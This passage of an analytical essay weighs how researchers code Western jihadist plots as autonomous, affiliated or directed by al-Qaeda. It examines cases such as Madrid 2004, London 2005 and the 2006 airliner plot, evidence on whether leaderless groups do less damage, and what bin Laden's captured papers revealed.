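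Researchers also need a rule for cases where they know too little. Sageman attributed a plot to al-Qaeda whenever he was in doubt, to avoid missing any central coordination. Jordán classed a cell as independent unless he had reliable information linking it to the organization. He therefore provisionally counted a December 2010 plot against the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* as unlinked. Sageman's draft attributes the plot to al-Qaeda because Ilyas Kashmiri, a Pakistani militant who had joined the organization, had encouraged two of the plotters.

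### Training, contact and orders

In Crone and Harrow's study, the share of plots that count as autonomous depends on the test. From 1997 to 2003, every plot in their data had a tie to an international organization and a member who had trained abroad. From 2004 to 2008, 55 percent of plots had a member who had travelled to a conflict zone, 37 percent had a member who had trained abroad, and only about 30 percent had a tie to an international organization. They concluded that most plots were still not autonomous, but this holds only on the travel test, which they call the weakest of their indicators because someone may visit Pakistan or Iraq without meeting any militants. On either of the other two tests, most plots after 2003 were autonomous.

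Crone and Harrow's figure for training is also very close to that of Sageman, who found that about 40 percent of the networks active in the last five years of his survey had a member with foreign training. The two studies describe much the same facts, but Sageman calls the result a leaderless jihad and Crone and Harrow call it mostly affiliated.

Sageman's wording was sometimes stronger than his data. He told the senators that the 25 autonomous plots of those five years had "no connections whatsoever" with any formal transnational terrorist organization. Yet he counted 12 networks with trained members in the same period and only eight plots that an organization controlled, so at least four of the networks he classed as autonomous must have had a member who trained with al-Qaeda or an ally. He also mentioned four men in the autonomous group who were in direct contact with al-Qaeda's allies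 abroad through the internet. Jordán classed only one of these four as linked, which suggests that neither he nor Sageman had a settled rule for classifying online contact.

The Hofstad network, Sageman's standard example of a leaderless group, is one of the harder cases to code. Silber reports that some of its members trained in a camp run by Jaysh-i-Muhammad, a Pakistani group allied with al-Qaeda, and Sageman's training table lists the network as trained by an ally. Mohammed Bouyeri, who killed Theo van Gogh, had not trained anywhere, and the trained members did not know of his plan, so Sageman listed him separately. Crone and Harrow use the network to illustrate autonomous terrorism, although by their rule a single trained member should make it affiliated. Jordán found no evidence of a training camp.

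Plotters who trained with a militant group were also not always acting on its orders. According to Circling the Lion's Den's *The Westerners who train for jihad in Pakistan* (2010), a blog post on an earlier edition of Cruickshank's survey, al-Qaeda and its allies in Pakistan had provided direction or training in just over half of the 21 serious plots the survey covered. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, gave separate figures for training and direction that year, citing Cruickshank's estimate that militants in 11 major plots had trained in Pakistan and that groups there had directed eight. If these figures come from the same 21 plots, as they appear to, militants had trained in Pakistan in 52 percent of the plots, and groups there had directed 38 percent.

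Sageman did not assume that al-Qaeda controlled everyone who had passed through its Afghan camps before 2001, but he did assume that it controlled the British plotters of 2004 and 2005, because they had allegedly trained with it. He thought this second assumption had probably led him to overstate the role of organizations, and the fertilizer bomb plot of 2004 shows why.

In that plot a group of young men from Crawley, south of London, bought half a ton of fertilizer to make a bomb. They had gone to Pakistan hoping to fight in Afghanistan, and had met people working for Abdul Hadi al-Iraqi, an al-Qaeda commander. Sageman, who read the trial transcripts, concluded that al-Qaeda turned them down as fighters and encouraged them to keep sending supplies. He thought they decided for themselves to attack Britain and merely informed al-Qaeda. Silber, citing the same trial, quotes a conspirator's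 testimony that al-Iraqi's people told the group's leader, Omar Khyam, that there was no room for him in Afghanistan and that he should carry out operations in Britain. By Sageman's account the plot was affiliated with al-Qaeda, and by Silber's al-Qaeda at least proposed it. Sageman had argued against Hoffman that court records were better evidence than published intelligence. They are, but he and Silber drew on the same trial and still disagreed about whether the idea of attacking Britain came from al-Qaeda.

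The training was just as ambiguous. New America describes it as sponsored by al-Qaeda. Silber reports that the men arranged it with a local religious teacher and paid him and his son for the guns, food and tents. Sageman attributed this plot to al-Qaeda and still found that most plots were autonomous. Counting it as autonomous would raise his five-year figure from 76 to 79 percent.

### Homegrown and autonomous

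Crone and Harrow separated autonomy from belonging, which they measured by birthplace, citizenship, where a person spent his teenage years, and whether he had lived in the West for more than five years. The attackers had become local by the looser measures, since after 2003 about 95 percent had lived in the West for more than five years and about 85 percent had spent most of their formative years there. They had not become local by the stricter measures of birthplace and citizenship. About 57 percent had been born elsewhere, fewer than half held Western citizenship, and only 27 percent of plots consisted entirely of people born in the West. The typical group mixed people who had grown up in the country with others who had arrived as teenagers or adults.

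A plot can be autonomous without being homegrown, or the reverse. In 2006 two Lebanese students who had been in Germany for only a year tried to bomb two trains, apparently on their own initiative. Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, was born in Britain but belonged to al-Qaeda.

Sageman's draft conflates being homegrown with having no link to an outside organization. He wrote that 57 of his 63 plots, over 90 percent, were homegrown and had no link "whatsoever" to any outside terrorist organization. The 57 are all the plots except the six in which a group sent outsiders into the West, so they include 17 that he had himself attributed to al-Qaeda or its allies. Only 40 plots, or 63 percent, had no link to an organization. The higher figure supports his view that al-Qaeda had no agents or recruiters in the West, but it doesn't show who gave the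 orders.

Coders can also disagree about whether a plotter belongs in the West. Hammad Khurshid, the leader of a plot that Danish police broke up in September 2007, was born in Denmark, grew up in Pakistan, and returned to Denmark at 18. He later trained at a camp in Waziristan, Pakistan. Sageman's draft calls this al-Qaeda's first infiltration of the West by someone who held a Western passport by birth. Crone and Harrow class the plot as internal, meaning its members belonged in Denmark, although they rate the degree of belonging as low. Some doubt about Khurshid's orders remained after his trial, where prosecutors said he had come home to carry out an attack and his lawyers said he had come to buy night-vision equipment.

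Crone and Harrow suspected that autonomous plots were a passing phase. They thought pressure on militants after 2001 had left would-be fighters few places to go abroad, and that people would seek out foreign groups again once Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia became accessible. Later counts support only part of this. Cruickshank found four serious plots linked to Pakistan in 2010, more than in any year since 2004. But in Jordán's data, unlinked incidents rose from 18 in the first half of the decade to 26 in the second, while linked ones fell from 24 to 17. Foreign involvement became less common but more varied, as the number of foreign organizations tied to at least one plot doubled from four to eight.

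### The airliner plot of 2006

The plot to destroy airliners over the Atlantic with liquid bombs, which British police stopped in August 2006, is linked to al-Qaeda under all these tests. The plotters were in almost daily contact with al-Qaeda, which was rare in Sageman's survey. New America reports that al-Qaeda had trained them in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2005 and 2006. Jordán links them to al-Qaeda, and Silber counts them among the Westerners whom al-Qaeda sent back. The plot would also count as affiliated under Crone and Harrow's rule, because one member's training is enough.

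According to Sageman's draft, the plot's leaders were British citizens from immigrant families who had been active in Islamist politics in England and went to Pakistan hoping to fight. There Rashid Rauf, a fugitive from Birmingham, put them in touch with Abu Ubaydah al-Masri, who ran al-Qaeda's operations abroad. Al-Masri had them trained and persuaded them to attack England. So even the clearest case of a directed plot began with the kind of group of friends Sageman described and then came under the kind of direction Hoffman described. Sageman thought people who spoke of a resurgent al-Qaeda had mistaken the complexity of this one plot for a recovery.

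### The London bombings of 7 July 2005

Researchers have coded the London bombings differently as the evidence has changed. Crone and Harrow classed the attack as internal and affiliated because two of the bombers, Mohammad Sidique Khan and Shehzad Tanweer, had travelled to Pakistan. Sageman listed it in 2009 as an al-Qaeda operation, but only because of the bombers' alleged training. He had found no evidence that the men communicated extensively with al-Qaeda while preparing the attack, or that al-Qaeda paid for it. Jordán recorded training in Pakistan and a tie to al-Qaeda. Silber adds that Khan trained with a Kashmiri group, Harkat-ul-Mujahidin, before he reached a camp associated with al-Qaeda.

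Sageman later went much further. In his draft, he wrote that the leaders of the London bombings, of the failed attack on the same transport system two weeks later, and of the airliner plot had all met al-Masri through Rauf and had "accepted al Qaeda command and control". In the same passage, he also says that the volunteers supplied the initiative and driving force. The two statements are compatible only if the initiative was the decision to go abroad and fight, because on his own account al-Masri talked them into attacking Britain.

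Independent evidence supports this conclusion. *British Islamic extremist terrorism* (Herrington, 2015) reports that the researcher Raffaello Pantucci concluded from decrypted files, recovered in Germany in 2012, that Rauf had guided both London operations of July 2005 as well as the airliner plot. The best evidence now available therefore indicates that the London bombings were directed, but that evidence took years to appear. Someone coding the attack from what was public in the summer of 2005 would have wrongly called it autonomous.

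### The Madrid bombings of 2004

The Madrid bombings are harder to code. Sageman's draft still treated them as autonomous, calling them "purely homegrown", with no link to al-Qaeda or its allies. Crone and Harrow disagree on both counts. They class the attack as affiliated rather than autonomous, and as external rather than homegrown because the group's members came from several countries and had weaker roots in Spain. The plot formed around a Tunisian man of about 36 who had arrived in Spain at 24.

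Jordán found no sign that the Madrid bombers had attended a training camp, but he recorded ties to al-Qaeda and to the Moroccan Islamic Combatant Group, relying on a 2010 article by Fernando Reinares, a Spanish scholar of terrorism. Silber included Madrid among his 16 plots, but not among those in which al-Qaeda sent volunteers back. He traced the local scene to preachers such as Abu Dahdah, who spread al-Qaeda's message in the city and had only weak links to the group's core.

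Madrid is autonomous if only training counts, and affiliated if a tie to an organization is enough. It would count as directed only if an organization's leaders had ordered or controlled it, and links to several groups do not show that. In 2008 Sciolino and Schmitt reported that evidence was undermining earlier claims of a link to al-Qaeda, but two years later Reinares again made the case for one. "Affiliated" is the best label given what the studies agree on, though new evidence could still change it to "directed". The choice matters more than a single entry in a list of 60 or 85 usually would, because the attack killed 191 people. Any comparison of the harm done by autonomous and organized plots therefore depends heavily on how Madrid is coded.

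### Britain, and the years after 2006

The counts for Britain support Hoffman better than the counts for the West as a whole do. Drawing largely on court transcripts, Herrington argues that al-Qaeda directed all four of Britain's major plots between 2003 and 2006. By his account, Pantucci found that it directed three and Silber at least one. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center concluded from the British trials that figures in the Afghan-Pakistani border region had at least partly directed most of Britain's major plots since 2001, and suggested that this cast doubt on the whole idea of a leaderless jihad. It does for Britain in those years, but all these findings concern only major plots, and Sageman had expected al-Qaeda's links to be strongest in Britain.

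Herrington thinks Hoffman was right about Britain until 2006 and Sageman's account fits better afterwards, when al-Qaeda's involvement ended and British militants did what they could on their own. Dividing the period by date is more useful than giving a single percentage for all of it, but the change was less abrupt than he suggests. In April 2009 British police broke up a suspected plot in Manchester that New America, Sageman's draft and Jordán all trace to al-Qaeda in Pakistan. Jordán puts it in his less certain category, for incidents that led neither to an attack nor to a conviction for the plot.

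Sageman told the Senate in October 2009 that the idea of a resurgent al-Qaeda in the West had "no empirical foundation". His survey ended in December 2008, so it did not include the Manchester case or a plot to bomb the New York subway. Police had identified the leader of the New York plot, Najibullah Zazi, a few weeks before Sageman testified. In his draft, Sageman attributes both plots to al-Qaeda, along with a third in Oslo, and says that all three groups had used the same email contact in Peshawar. According to New America, the Manchester and New York groups had trained with al-Qaeda in the autumn of 2008, a few months after Sageman and Hoffman argued in *Foreign Affairs* about whether al-Qaeda could still mount such plots.

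## Whether groups without leaders do less damage

Even if most plots were autonomous, as Sageman said, al-Qaeda could still have been the greater threat, as Hoffman said, if the autonomous groups were weak. In Senate testimony in October 2009, Sageman acknowledged that critics were playing down the autonomous groups as weak, and he answered them with figures on how the plots in his survey had ended.

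### What training was worth

For this comparison Sageman counted networks of plotters instead of plots, since one network sometimes carried out several attacks. He called a network trained if any member had attended a camp abroad, even one who had no part in the plot, and successful if it killed or injured anyone. The last column adds up the deaths he reported.

| Training | Networks | Killed or injured someone | Bombs failed | Arrested first | Deaths |
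|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By al-Qaeda | 16 | 3 | 2 | 11 | about 3,060 |
| By an allied group | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | at most 17 |
| None | 20 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 192 |

Sageman concluded that training doubles a network's chance of success. On his totals, five of the 26 trained networks succeeded (19 percent), compared with two of the 20 untrained ones (10 percent). The outcomes for the untrained networks add up to 21, not 20, so he must have miscounted one.

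The numbers are too small to show that training helped. Of the 46 networks, 26 were trained. Seven networks succeeded, five of them trained. If training made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favor of training about 33 percent of the time. Counting 21 untrained networks instead of 20 lowers the figure only to 31 percent. Sageman also left out the murder of Theo van Gogh, on the ground that an assassination requires no training, and said that training then quadrupled the chance of success. Chance would produce even that gap about 18 percent of the time.

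None of this shows that training is useless, because there have been too few networks to tell. A researcher would need roughly 200 of each kind to reliably detect a real difference between success rates of 20 and 10 percent. In the last five years of the survey, one of 12 trained networks and two of 16 untrained ones succeeded. Sageman took this as a sign that training had become less important, but three successes are too few to show a trend.

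Deaths are no better a guide, because two attacks account for nearly all of them. Excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001, trained networks killed at most 75 people. Untrained networks killed 192, of whom 191 died in Madrid and the other was van Gogh. If the Madrid bombers had the foreign ties that Sageman denied, untrained networks without such ties killed only one person in the West in 16 years, which would strongly support the view that leaderless groups are weak.

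The arrests are more informative because there were more of them. Police stopped 18 of the 26 trained networks (69 percent) and about four-fifths of the untrained ones. Nothing in Sageman's survey supports the claim by advocates of leaderless resistance that small independent groups are harder to find.

### Casualties per attack

In *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda* (2011), Scott Helfstein and Dominick Wright, researchers at the Combating Terrorism Center, compared 23 attacks and failed attempts around the world between 1993 and 2003. They assigned an attack to al-Qaeda's "core" if a participant was within two personal links of bin Laden or Zawahiri. They assigned it to the "periphery" if the participants had only weaker ties, such as time in a training camp or membership of an allied group, and to the "movement" if they had no clear link.

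The core hurt someone in six of its 12 attempts, the periphery in six of nine, and the movement in two of two. But the core killed or injured an average of 452 people per attempt, compared with 173 for the periphery and 13 for the movement. Helfstein and Wright concluded that the movement succeeds more often and the core does more harm when it succeeds.

Both halves of this conclusion depend on very few attacks. The core's average comes almost entirely from the 1998 embassy bombing in Nairobi, which killed or injured 5,223 people. Without it, the core's average falls to 18, not far above the movement's. Half of the core's attempts hurt nobody. Helfstein and Wright acknowledge that the averages are very sensitive to a few large attacks, and their table leaves out the September 2001 attacks, which would raise the core's average again. Al-Qaeda's core therefore seems to usually fail but occasionally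 kill on a scale nobody else in the movement has matched.

The movement's perfect record is even less reliable. It consists of only two attacks, and nobody keeps a complete list of failed plots. Failures by unknown people with no famous connections are the easiest to miss. Sageman searched hard for foiled plots in his survey and found that police had arrested most of the untrained networks before they could act.

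Success rates also don't account for what the attackers were trying to do. A third of the core's attempts were against military, police or diplomatic targets, while neither of the movement's two attempts was. A group that plans a modest attack should succeed more often than one that tries to sink a warship. The result for the periphery may be the most useful. Its median attack killed or injured 66 people, compared with fewer than one for the core. Helfstein and Wright suggest that the periphery had enough help to mount large attacks but drew less attention from intelligence agencies than bin Laden's circle did.

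### Bombs and guns

How much an organization helps attackers also depends on the weapon. In *Jihad on Main Street*, a Stanford honors thesis, Lohmann (2010) examined 26 jihadist plots and attacks against the American homeland between September 2001 and December 2009 and judged seven serious. The serious bombing plots came from people who had contact with established jihadist groups and access to their camps, while the serious shooting plots came from people with criminal or military experience, whether or not they knew any jihadists abroad. Seven cases are not many, but the distinction makes sense because bombing requires skills that few people have, while many Americans have learned to use a gun for reasons unrelated to jihad.

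Lohmann explains the difference using Michael Kenney's research on how drug traffickers and terrorists learn. Kenney separates technical knowledge, which a manual can convey, from practical skill, which people acquire only by working with someone experienced or by doing the thing themselves. The internet spreads technical knowledge well but practical skill poorly. If so, Sageman's autonomous groups could not replace the camps by going online, which he thought they were trying to do.

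Kenney was not impressed by the trained militants either. After studying the Madrid and London bombings, he concluded that Islamic militants learn, "but not particularly well". Constant police pressure makes practice difficult, and the experience of bombers who die in their attacks is lost. Jeffrey Bale, whom Lohmann also discusses, attributes poor skills to a lack of contact with veterans. Sageman's figures fit Kenney's explanation somewhat better, because groups that had trained abroad or had succeeded before carried out six of the ten attacks in which bombs failed to go off.

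### Whether networks beat hierarchies

These outcome figures bear on an older argument about organization. After September 2001, many analysts came to believe that loose networks had an inherent advantage over hierarchies, including the governments that fight them. The best-known advocate of this view was the defense analyst John Arquilla, who had written with David Ronfeldt on what they called "netwar". His Los Angeles Times article *It Takes a Network* opposed creating a Department of Homeland Security because "a hierarchy is a clumsy tool to use against a nimble network". Six years later he told Congress much the same. Arquilla (2008), also titled *It Takes a Network*, described the age of terror as an "organizational race" to build networks, which al-Qaeda had entered two decades earlier and the United States only after 2001. Jones (2006) found that the belief in an inherent advantage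 had become a consensus, and listed Hoffman among those who had called the networks nimble.

In a hierarchy, information has to travel up to the people who decide and back down, which is slow. Members of a network can talk to one another directly, try things out without permission, and add new groups at the edges. If the police remove one member, others who can do the same job take over, and a captured cell knows too little to betray the rest. Beam made this last argument, and Tucker (2001) counted the cells of leaderless resistance among the units that can make up a terrorist network.

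Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones (2008), in *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks*, trace much of this optimism to research on business. Legitimate firms that work through loose partnerships adapt quickly to changing markets. But these firms can meet openly, sue a partner who cheats them, and hire strangers. Militants can't, so they have to rely on personal trust, which limits them in several ways.

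Trust limits growth because people extend it mainly to friends and relatives. In one sample of Italy's Red Brigades, a left-wing militant group of the 1970s, 70 percent of recruits already had a friend inside. Sageman's "bunch of guys" finding supports this, so the pattern he took as a sign of the movement's vitality may also limit its size. Secrecy makes it hard for members to warn or correct each other, because they know little about each other's plans. Disagreements about tactics also tend to become splits when no one has the authority to settle them. The Egyptian militants who killed President Anwar al-Sadat in 1981 were a coalition of autonomous groups that had agreed to coordinate only the year before. Their leaders disagreed about whether to strike, and some learned of the plan only hours beforehand. An uprising followed, and the government crushed it within days.

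Left-wing terrorists in Germany in the 1970s usually had a hierarchy and a division of labor, and met regularly at universities. They seldom informed on their comrades when the police caught them. Right-wing groups of the same period were loose and scattered. The authorities routinely infiltrated them, and captured members often informed on the others.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones chose prominent cases, reasoning that famous networks should best display a network's strengths. That is a fair defense, but such a selection can't establish how often networks and hierarchies fail, and some of the cases fit badly. They cite Aum Shinrikyo's split as an example of what happens to networks that grow, although Asahara had run it as an extreme hierarchy. They also praise the Shining Path as cohesive and enduring because it was built around Guzman. Hierarchies are better at holding together while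 their leaders are free, but the Shining Path's dependence on Guzman was also why it broke up after the police captured him.

Their definition of a network also requires members to deal with one another repeatedly over time. Beam's phantom cells never deal with one another, so they avoid such quarrels but cannot act together. Tucker thought centralized organizations have distinct advantages on balance. He complained that Sageman and Hoffman had argued over whether al-Qaeda was a network without asking whether being one would make it stronger.

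### Recruits without control

The clearest gain from decentralization is in recruitment, but it can also make groups easier to infiltrate, as happened in Italy. Several left-wing underground groups there let local squads run their own affairs. The squads could bring in whole groups of supporters at once without waiting for anyone above them to check the newcomers, and as a result the state infiltrated them on a large scale. Many of these groups later centralized for security, and the Red Brigades tightened their control over who could join. Beam argued nearly the reverse, that hierarchy lets informers in.

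A movement that no one controls may also kill people whom its more strategic members would have preferred to spare. The Quebec Liberation Front, which wanted independence for the province, looked like a single organization from outside but consisted of groups of friends and relatives. In October 1970 one cell kidnapped a British diplomat. Another, which seems not to have known the plan, then kidnapped the Quebec labor minister, Pierre Laporte. The first cell announced that the front would release both men if the government met two of its demands, but the second insisted on all of them. The cells had no reliable way to agree on a position and no one who could impose one, although they were not rivals. Laporte's captors killed him, and the front lost its popular support.

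Algeria's Islamic Salvation Front, a party the government banned after it did well in elections in 1991, had a similar problem on a larger scale. Its exiled leaders in the United States and Germany wanted to look respectable, while leaders at home would not renounce violence. Nobody firmly controlled all the armed groups, and the brutality of some of them discredited the party. The findings in *Explaining Terrorism* about attacks against civilians suggest that such cases are not unusual.

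The history of Jemaah Islamiyah, a jihadist organization in Southeast Asia, suggests that looser organization is not necessarily less deadly. Its founder, Abdullah Sungkar, allowed no rival centers of power. After he died in 1999 the organization split, partly because of al-Qaeda's influence, and a militant minority carried out a series of attacks between 2000 and 2005 that the more moderate majority did not want. Weak leadership can therefore hurt a group's cause and hurt the public even more.

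### Attackers who act alone

The record is mixed on whether people acting alone do less damage than organized groups. *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?* (Schuurman and Carthy, 2023) reviews the research on lone actors, whom it defines as people who plan and carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy and are not active members of an established group. By 2015 lone actors had carried out 25 percent of terrorist attacks in the United States, although they made up only 6 percent of the perpetrators. Part of that gap exists because a group attack has several perpetrators by definition. But lone attackers in the United States have also killed and injured more people than groups have.

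Elsewhere, groups remain deadlier than lone attackers, especially groups that use suicide attacks. The difference may depend more on the country than on the attacker. Where the police are good at breaking up organizations, most of the remaining threat will come from people who belong to none, and where guns are easy to get, those people can do a lot of harm. Lone attackers' plots are also simpler, so they are more likely to be carried out than the more ambitious plots of groups, which give the police more to notice. In Western Europe, lone-actor violence has risen since 2010, and since 2017 lone actors have been the largest category of perpetrators in fatal right-wing attacks.

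In *The Origins of America's Jihadists*, a RAND Corporation study, Jenkins (2017) identified 86 jihadist plots and 22 attacks in the United States between September 2001 and June 2017. The attacks killed fewer than 100 people, 49 of them in a single shooting in Orlando, Florida. Only one of the 25 attackers had trained abroad and come back clearly intending to attack. Over the same years, jihadist groups tried to strike the United States from abroad, mostly by getting a bomb onto an airliner, and failed every time.

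After September 2001 the organizations killed nobody in the United States, while people with at most loose ties to them killed dozens. But the organizations were not necessarily the lesser danger. Lohmann notes that the airliner bomb of December 2009, prepared by al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, could have caused more than 300 casualties if it had gone off, and the 2006 plot in Britain targeted several aircraft at once. One success would have done more damage than all 22 homegrown attacks. The organizations failed partly because governments had spent so heavily on stopping this kind of attack, and the toll would probably have been higher if governments had relaxed. This is Hoffman's strongest argument. But Sageman was right about where the threat lay, judging by the deaths that actually occurred in the United States.

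Schuurman and Carthy also give reason to doubt that many lone attackers are following any doctrine. They compared 45 lone actors with 58 people who attacked as part of a group, all of them right-wing extremists or jihadists in Western countries. The lone actors had spent less time in settings where they might have joined a group, were more isolated, and seemed to have weaker social skills. Beam imagined committed men choosing to work alone for security, but Schuurman and Carthy think these traits may have kept the lone actors out of groups.

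### What survival costs

A movement that does without leaders gives up coordination as well as skill. Jenkins found only occasional isolated attacks by American jihadists, with no group that had sustained a campaign and no underground that could support one. The GIA, by contrast, sent a trained team to France, paid for its operations, and was responsible for nine of the 14 attacks in Sageman's survey that hurt anyone. Those nine attacks killed 17 people, fewer than some lone gunmen have killed in an hour. But they were meant to pressure the French government over its role in Algeria, and that took repeated attacks by people working toward the same goal.

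Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones argued that al-Qaeda, too, would find it harder to stay united and act collectively as it became more of a network. This may still have been the better choice for leaders in hiding, who would otherwise have been found. But the Italian and German cases suggest that loosening a group's structure is not enough to make it safe. Members who still know and talk to one another can betray one another, and they have lost the discipline that might have prevented it. The protection Beam promised comes from having no contacts, but people with no contacts have nobody to teach them, which is one reason lone attackers so often use guns rather than bombs.

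## What captured al-Qaeda papers and the Islamic State added

Sageman and Hoffman argued about al-Qaeda without being able to read its internal discussions. In May 2011 American special forces killed bin Laden in the Pakistani garrison town of Abbottabad and took his computers and papers. Historians could then read what al-Qaeda's leaders had been telling one another. A few years later the Islamic State, which had begun as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, sent its own teams to Europe and also guided attackers its members had never met.

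### Bin Laden's letters

The American government released the Abbottabad papers in stages, and readers' impressions of bin Laden changed as more appeared. Poplin (2015), in *New Abbottabad Documents Released in Trial of Abid Naseer*, recalls that the first 17 documents, released in 2012, suggested that regional groups had largely sidelined him. Prosecutors introduced more than 150 further pages at Naseer's trial in Brooklyn. From those pages, the Intercept's *Al Qaeda Files* (2015) described bin Laden as a hands-on manager, frustrated by failed attacks but still sending long instructions on subjects as remote as palm oil in Somalia. In November 2017, the CIA declassified the remaining papers it intended to release.

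Nelly Lahoud, a political scientist at New America, had led the study of the first 17. For her book *The Bin Laden Papers* (2022), she and two assistants went through nearly 97,000 text files. Most were press articles and other public material, but about 6,000 Arabic pages were al-Qaeda's internal correspondence. Many letters were undated, and Lahoud told the Hoover Institution (2022) that she could not follow events until she had put them in order. For example, she was puzzled that bin Laden wrote in 2004 about an attack from November 2002, until she noticed that his associates were using their 2004 letters to brief him on the previous three years. He had issued public statements during that time but had not been in contact with his organization.

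Even afterwards, contact was slow. Bin Laden had no telephone or internet connection at Abbottabad. His household saved letters on what Lahoud takes to be SIM cards, which passed through two intermediaries and a courier who did not know what he was carrying. One man in North Waziristan opened the envelope and forwarded the other letters.

The collection has gaps. Al-Qaeda's rule was to destroy the cards, and a month before the raid bin Laden's chief associate reminded him to do so. Names and numbers of fighters often went into separate attachments, some of which are missing.

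### Lahoud's case that al-Qaeda was broken

Lahoud (2021) had already summarized her findings in a Foreign Affairs article, *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success*, where she wrote that al-Qaeda "shattered in the immediate aftermath of the Taliban regime's collapse". In 2004 an associate named Tawfiq wrote to bin Laden of the "weakness, failure, and aimlessness" that had followed. Others reported that money was short and Pakistani authorities had arrested 600 of their men.

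By her account, al-Qaeda carried out only one attack after September 2001. In November 2002 its men attacked a hotel used by Israelis in Mombasa, Kenya, and fired missiles at an Israeli airliner. That attack depended on men who had left Afghanistan before the American invasion. From 2004 until his death, bin Laden kept asking for operations, and his associates kept replying that they could not carry them out. American drones made even driving a car to a mechanic dangerous. In 2010 bin Laden warned that al-Qaeda would come to an end unless it changed its strategy.

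Bin Laden also could not command the groups that adopted al-Qaeda's name from 2003 onwards, in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere. Lahoud calls these affiliates a lifeline for an organization that could do little itself, but by 2010 bin Laden thought their indiscriminate killing had made them a liability. He wanted each to sign an agreement not to act or issue statements without permission. He had noticed journalists using the term "Al-Qaeda Central" and thought it was a good idea to create such a body.

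One kidnapping shows how little bin Laden could control. Al-Qaeda's North African affiliate, the one he got on with best, held several French hostages and believed it had almost reached a deal with the French government. Bin Laden then publicly threatened the hostages' lives unless France left Afghanistan, and the kidnappers learned of his threat from the news.

This evidence fits Sageman's 2008 claim that al-Qaeda's leaders still provided inspiration but could command few people. It also fits the view that the whole danger was exaggerated. Responsible Statecraft (2022) used Lahoud's book to support Glenn Carle, a former CIA officer who had argued in 2008 that only a handful of people in al-Qaeda could plan, organize and lead.

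### Her critics

In *A New Look at al-Qaeda through the Bin Laden Papers*, Yoram Schweitzer, a former Israeli intelligence officer, accepts that al-Qaeda was in dire straits after the invasion of Afghanistan but disputes that it stopped attacking when bin Laden went into hiding. He points to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who ran the unit for attacks abroad and still had money, men and links to other groups. In the year after the Taliban fell, al-Qaeda sent Richard Reid to bomb an airliner and sent a Tunisian who killed 22 people at a synagogue in Djerba. It also carried out the Mombasa attack, and Mohammed helped to pay for the Bali bombings, in which members of Jemaah Islamiyah killed 202 people. Schweitzer counts three attacks in total from the period before September 2001, when al-Qaeda had its Afghan bases.

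These cases show that al-Qaeda could continue without its leader's supervision, at least while Mohammed was free. Pakistani agents captured him in March 2003, and Lahoud's description fits the following years much better than it fits 2002.

Schweitzer also questions how much can be inferred from what the letters omit. Al-Qaeda killed Ahmad Shah Massoud, an Afghan commander who opposed the Taliban, two days before the September 2001 attacks. Lahoud agrees that al-Qaeda killed him, yet bin Laden's papers do not mention the killing as one of the organization's operations. The absence of a plot from his papers therefore does not show that al-Qaeda played no part in it.

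Jonathan Schanzer goes further and calls Lahoud's thesis false. He works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank whose Long War Journal had pressed the government for years to release the files. Schanzer writes that in his last year bin Laden was in regular touch with subordinates around the world, weighed in on key decisions from North Africa to Afghanistan, and oversaw plots against the West. He quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who said the agency was surprised to find bin Laden "micromanaging" his organization.

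Schanzer and Lahoud disagree less than this suggests. He says that all of these plots failed or were thwarted, and she describes a leader who sent out many instructions. They differ over whether giving instructions from hiding was a form of power. The hostage episode suggests that it often was not, and Schweitzer thinks the affiliates acted autonomously and were not used to taking orders. But the affiliates were fighting local wars. Whether al-Qaeda could still send attackers to the West depended more on the men around bin Laden's chief associate in Pakistan than on bin Laden himself.

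### The men who ran the plots

Shafaq News' *Inside the Waning Days of al Qaeda* reports that Lahoud found no evidence that al-Qaeda orchestrated the 2004 Madrid or 2005 London bombings. Her interviewer at Hoover, Cole Bunzel, took this as confirmation that the organization under bin Laden was not involved. The lack of evidence hardly confirms that, for the reason Schweitzer gives, and the files from Germany that implicated Rashid Rauf support the conclusion that al-Qaeda was involved in the London bombings.

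Investigators found al-Qaeda papers on an encrypted data chip taken from a suspect in 2011, including a 46-page account that CNN attributed to Rauf. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf*, by Raffaello Pantucci, draws on a report that Western security services believe he wrote. The report describes how Rauf assessed Khan and Tanweer before taking them to al-Masri. After they went home in February 2005, he kept advising them by messaging service, email and telephone.

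Rauf also prepared the leader of the group that tried to attack London's transport two weeks later, but lost direct contact with him once he was back in Britain. Rauf believed this loss of contact explained why the second plot failed when the first had succeeded. He had an obvious interest in crediting the first plot's success to his own management, and the report's attribution to him rests on what the security services believe. Still, the account is specific, and it agrees with what the two men's journeys and Schweitzer's sources suggest.

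Khan and Tanweer were in Pakistan in the winter of 2004–05, when bin Laden had only recently resumed contact with his associates, so his lieutenants could easily have run the plot without his knowledge. McConnell told the Senate in 2008 that the top leaders did not run al-Qaeda day to day, and the letters support his account.

The Abbottabad papers also contain evidence that al-Qaeda directed plots. At Naseer's trial, prosecutors produced a letter from early 2009 in which Saleh al-Somali, the head of external operations, told bin Laden that he had sent "a number of brothers to Britain". Just Security's *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email* adds that al-Somali let them choose their own targets and said his people had trained them as well as time and circumstances allowed. Naseer reported from Manchester in coded emails about brides and weddings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, his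 handler, whose email account was also used in the New York and Oslo plots, was acting for al-Somali.

None of the three plots hurt anybody. A planner in Peshawar supervised cells on two continents by email, and the same emails let the police find them. American investigators were watching the handler's account and found Zazi, who led the New York plot, when he wrote urgently for technical help. British prosecutors saw too little evidence to charge Naseer, but the Americans later convicted him, mainly on his emails.

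Another letter in the trial evidence describes the same weakness from the planners' side. According to The Intercept, the head of external operations admitted losing contact with men sent to Britain, Russia and Europe. He complained of weak commitment and missing travel documents, and because his men could not get weapons or materials, he suggested they use everyday objects. Al-Qaeda tried again in 2010, but that attempt also failed. The German blog abususu (2013) describes a plan to recruit Westerners, even from other jihadist groups, and send them home to enlist others and wait for orders.

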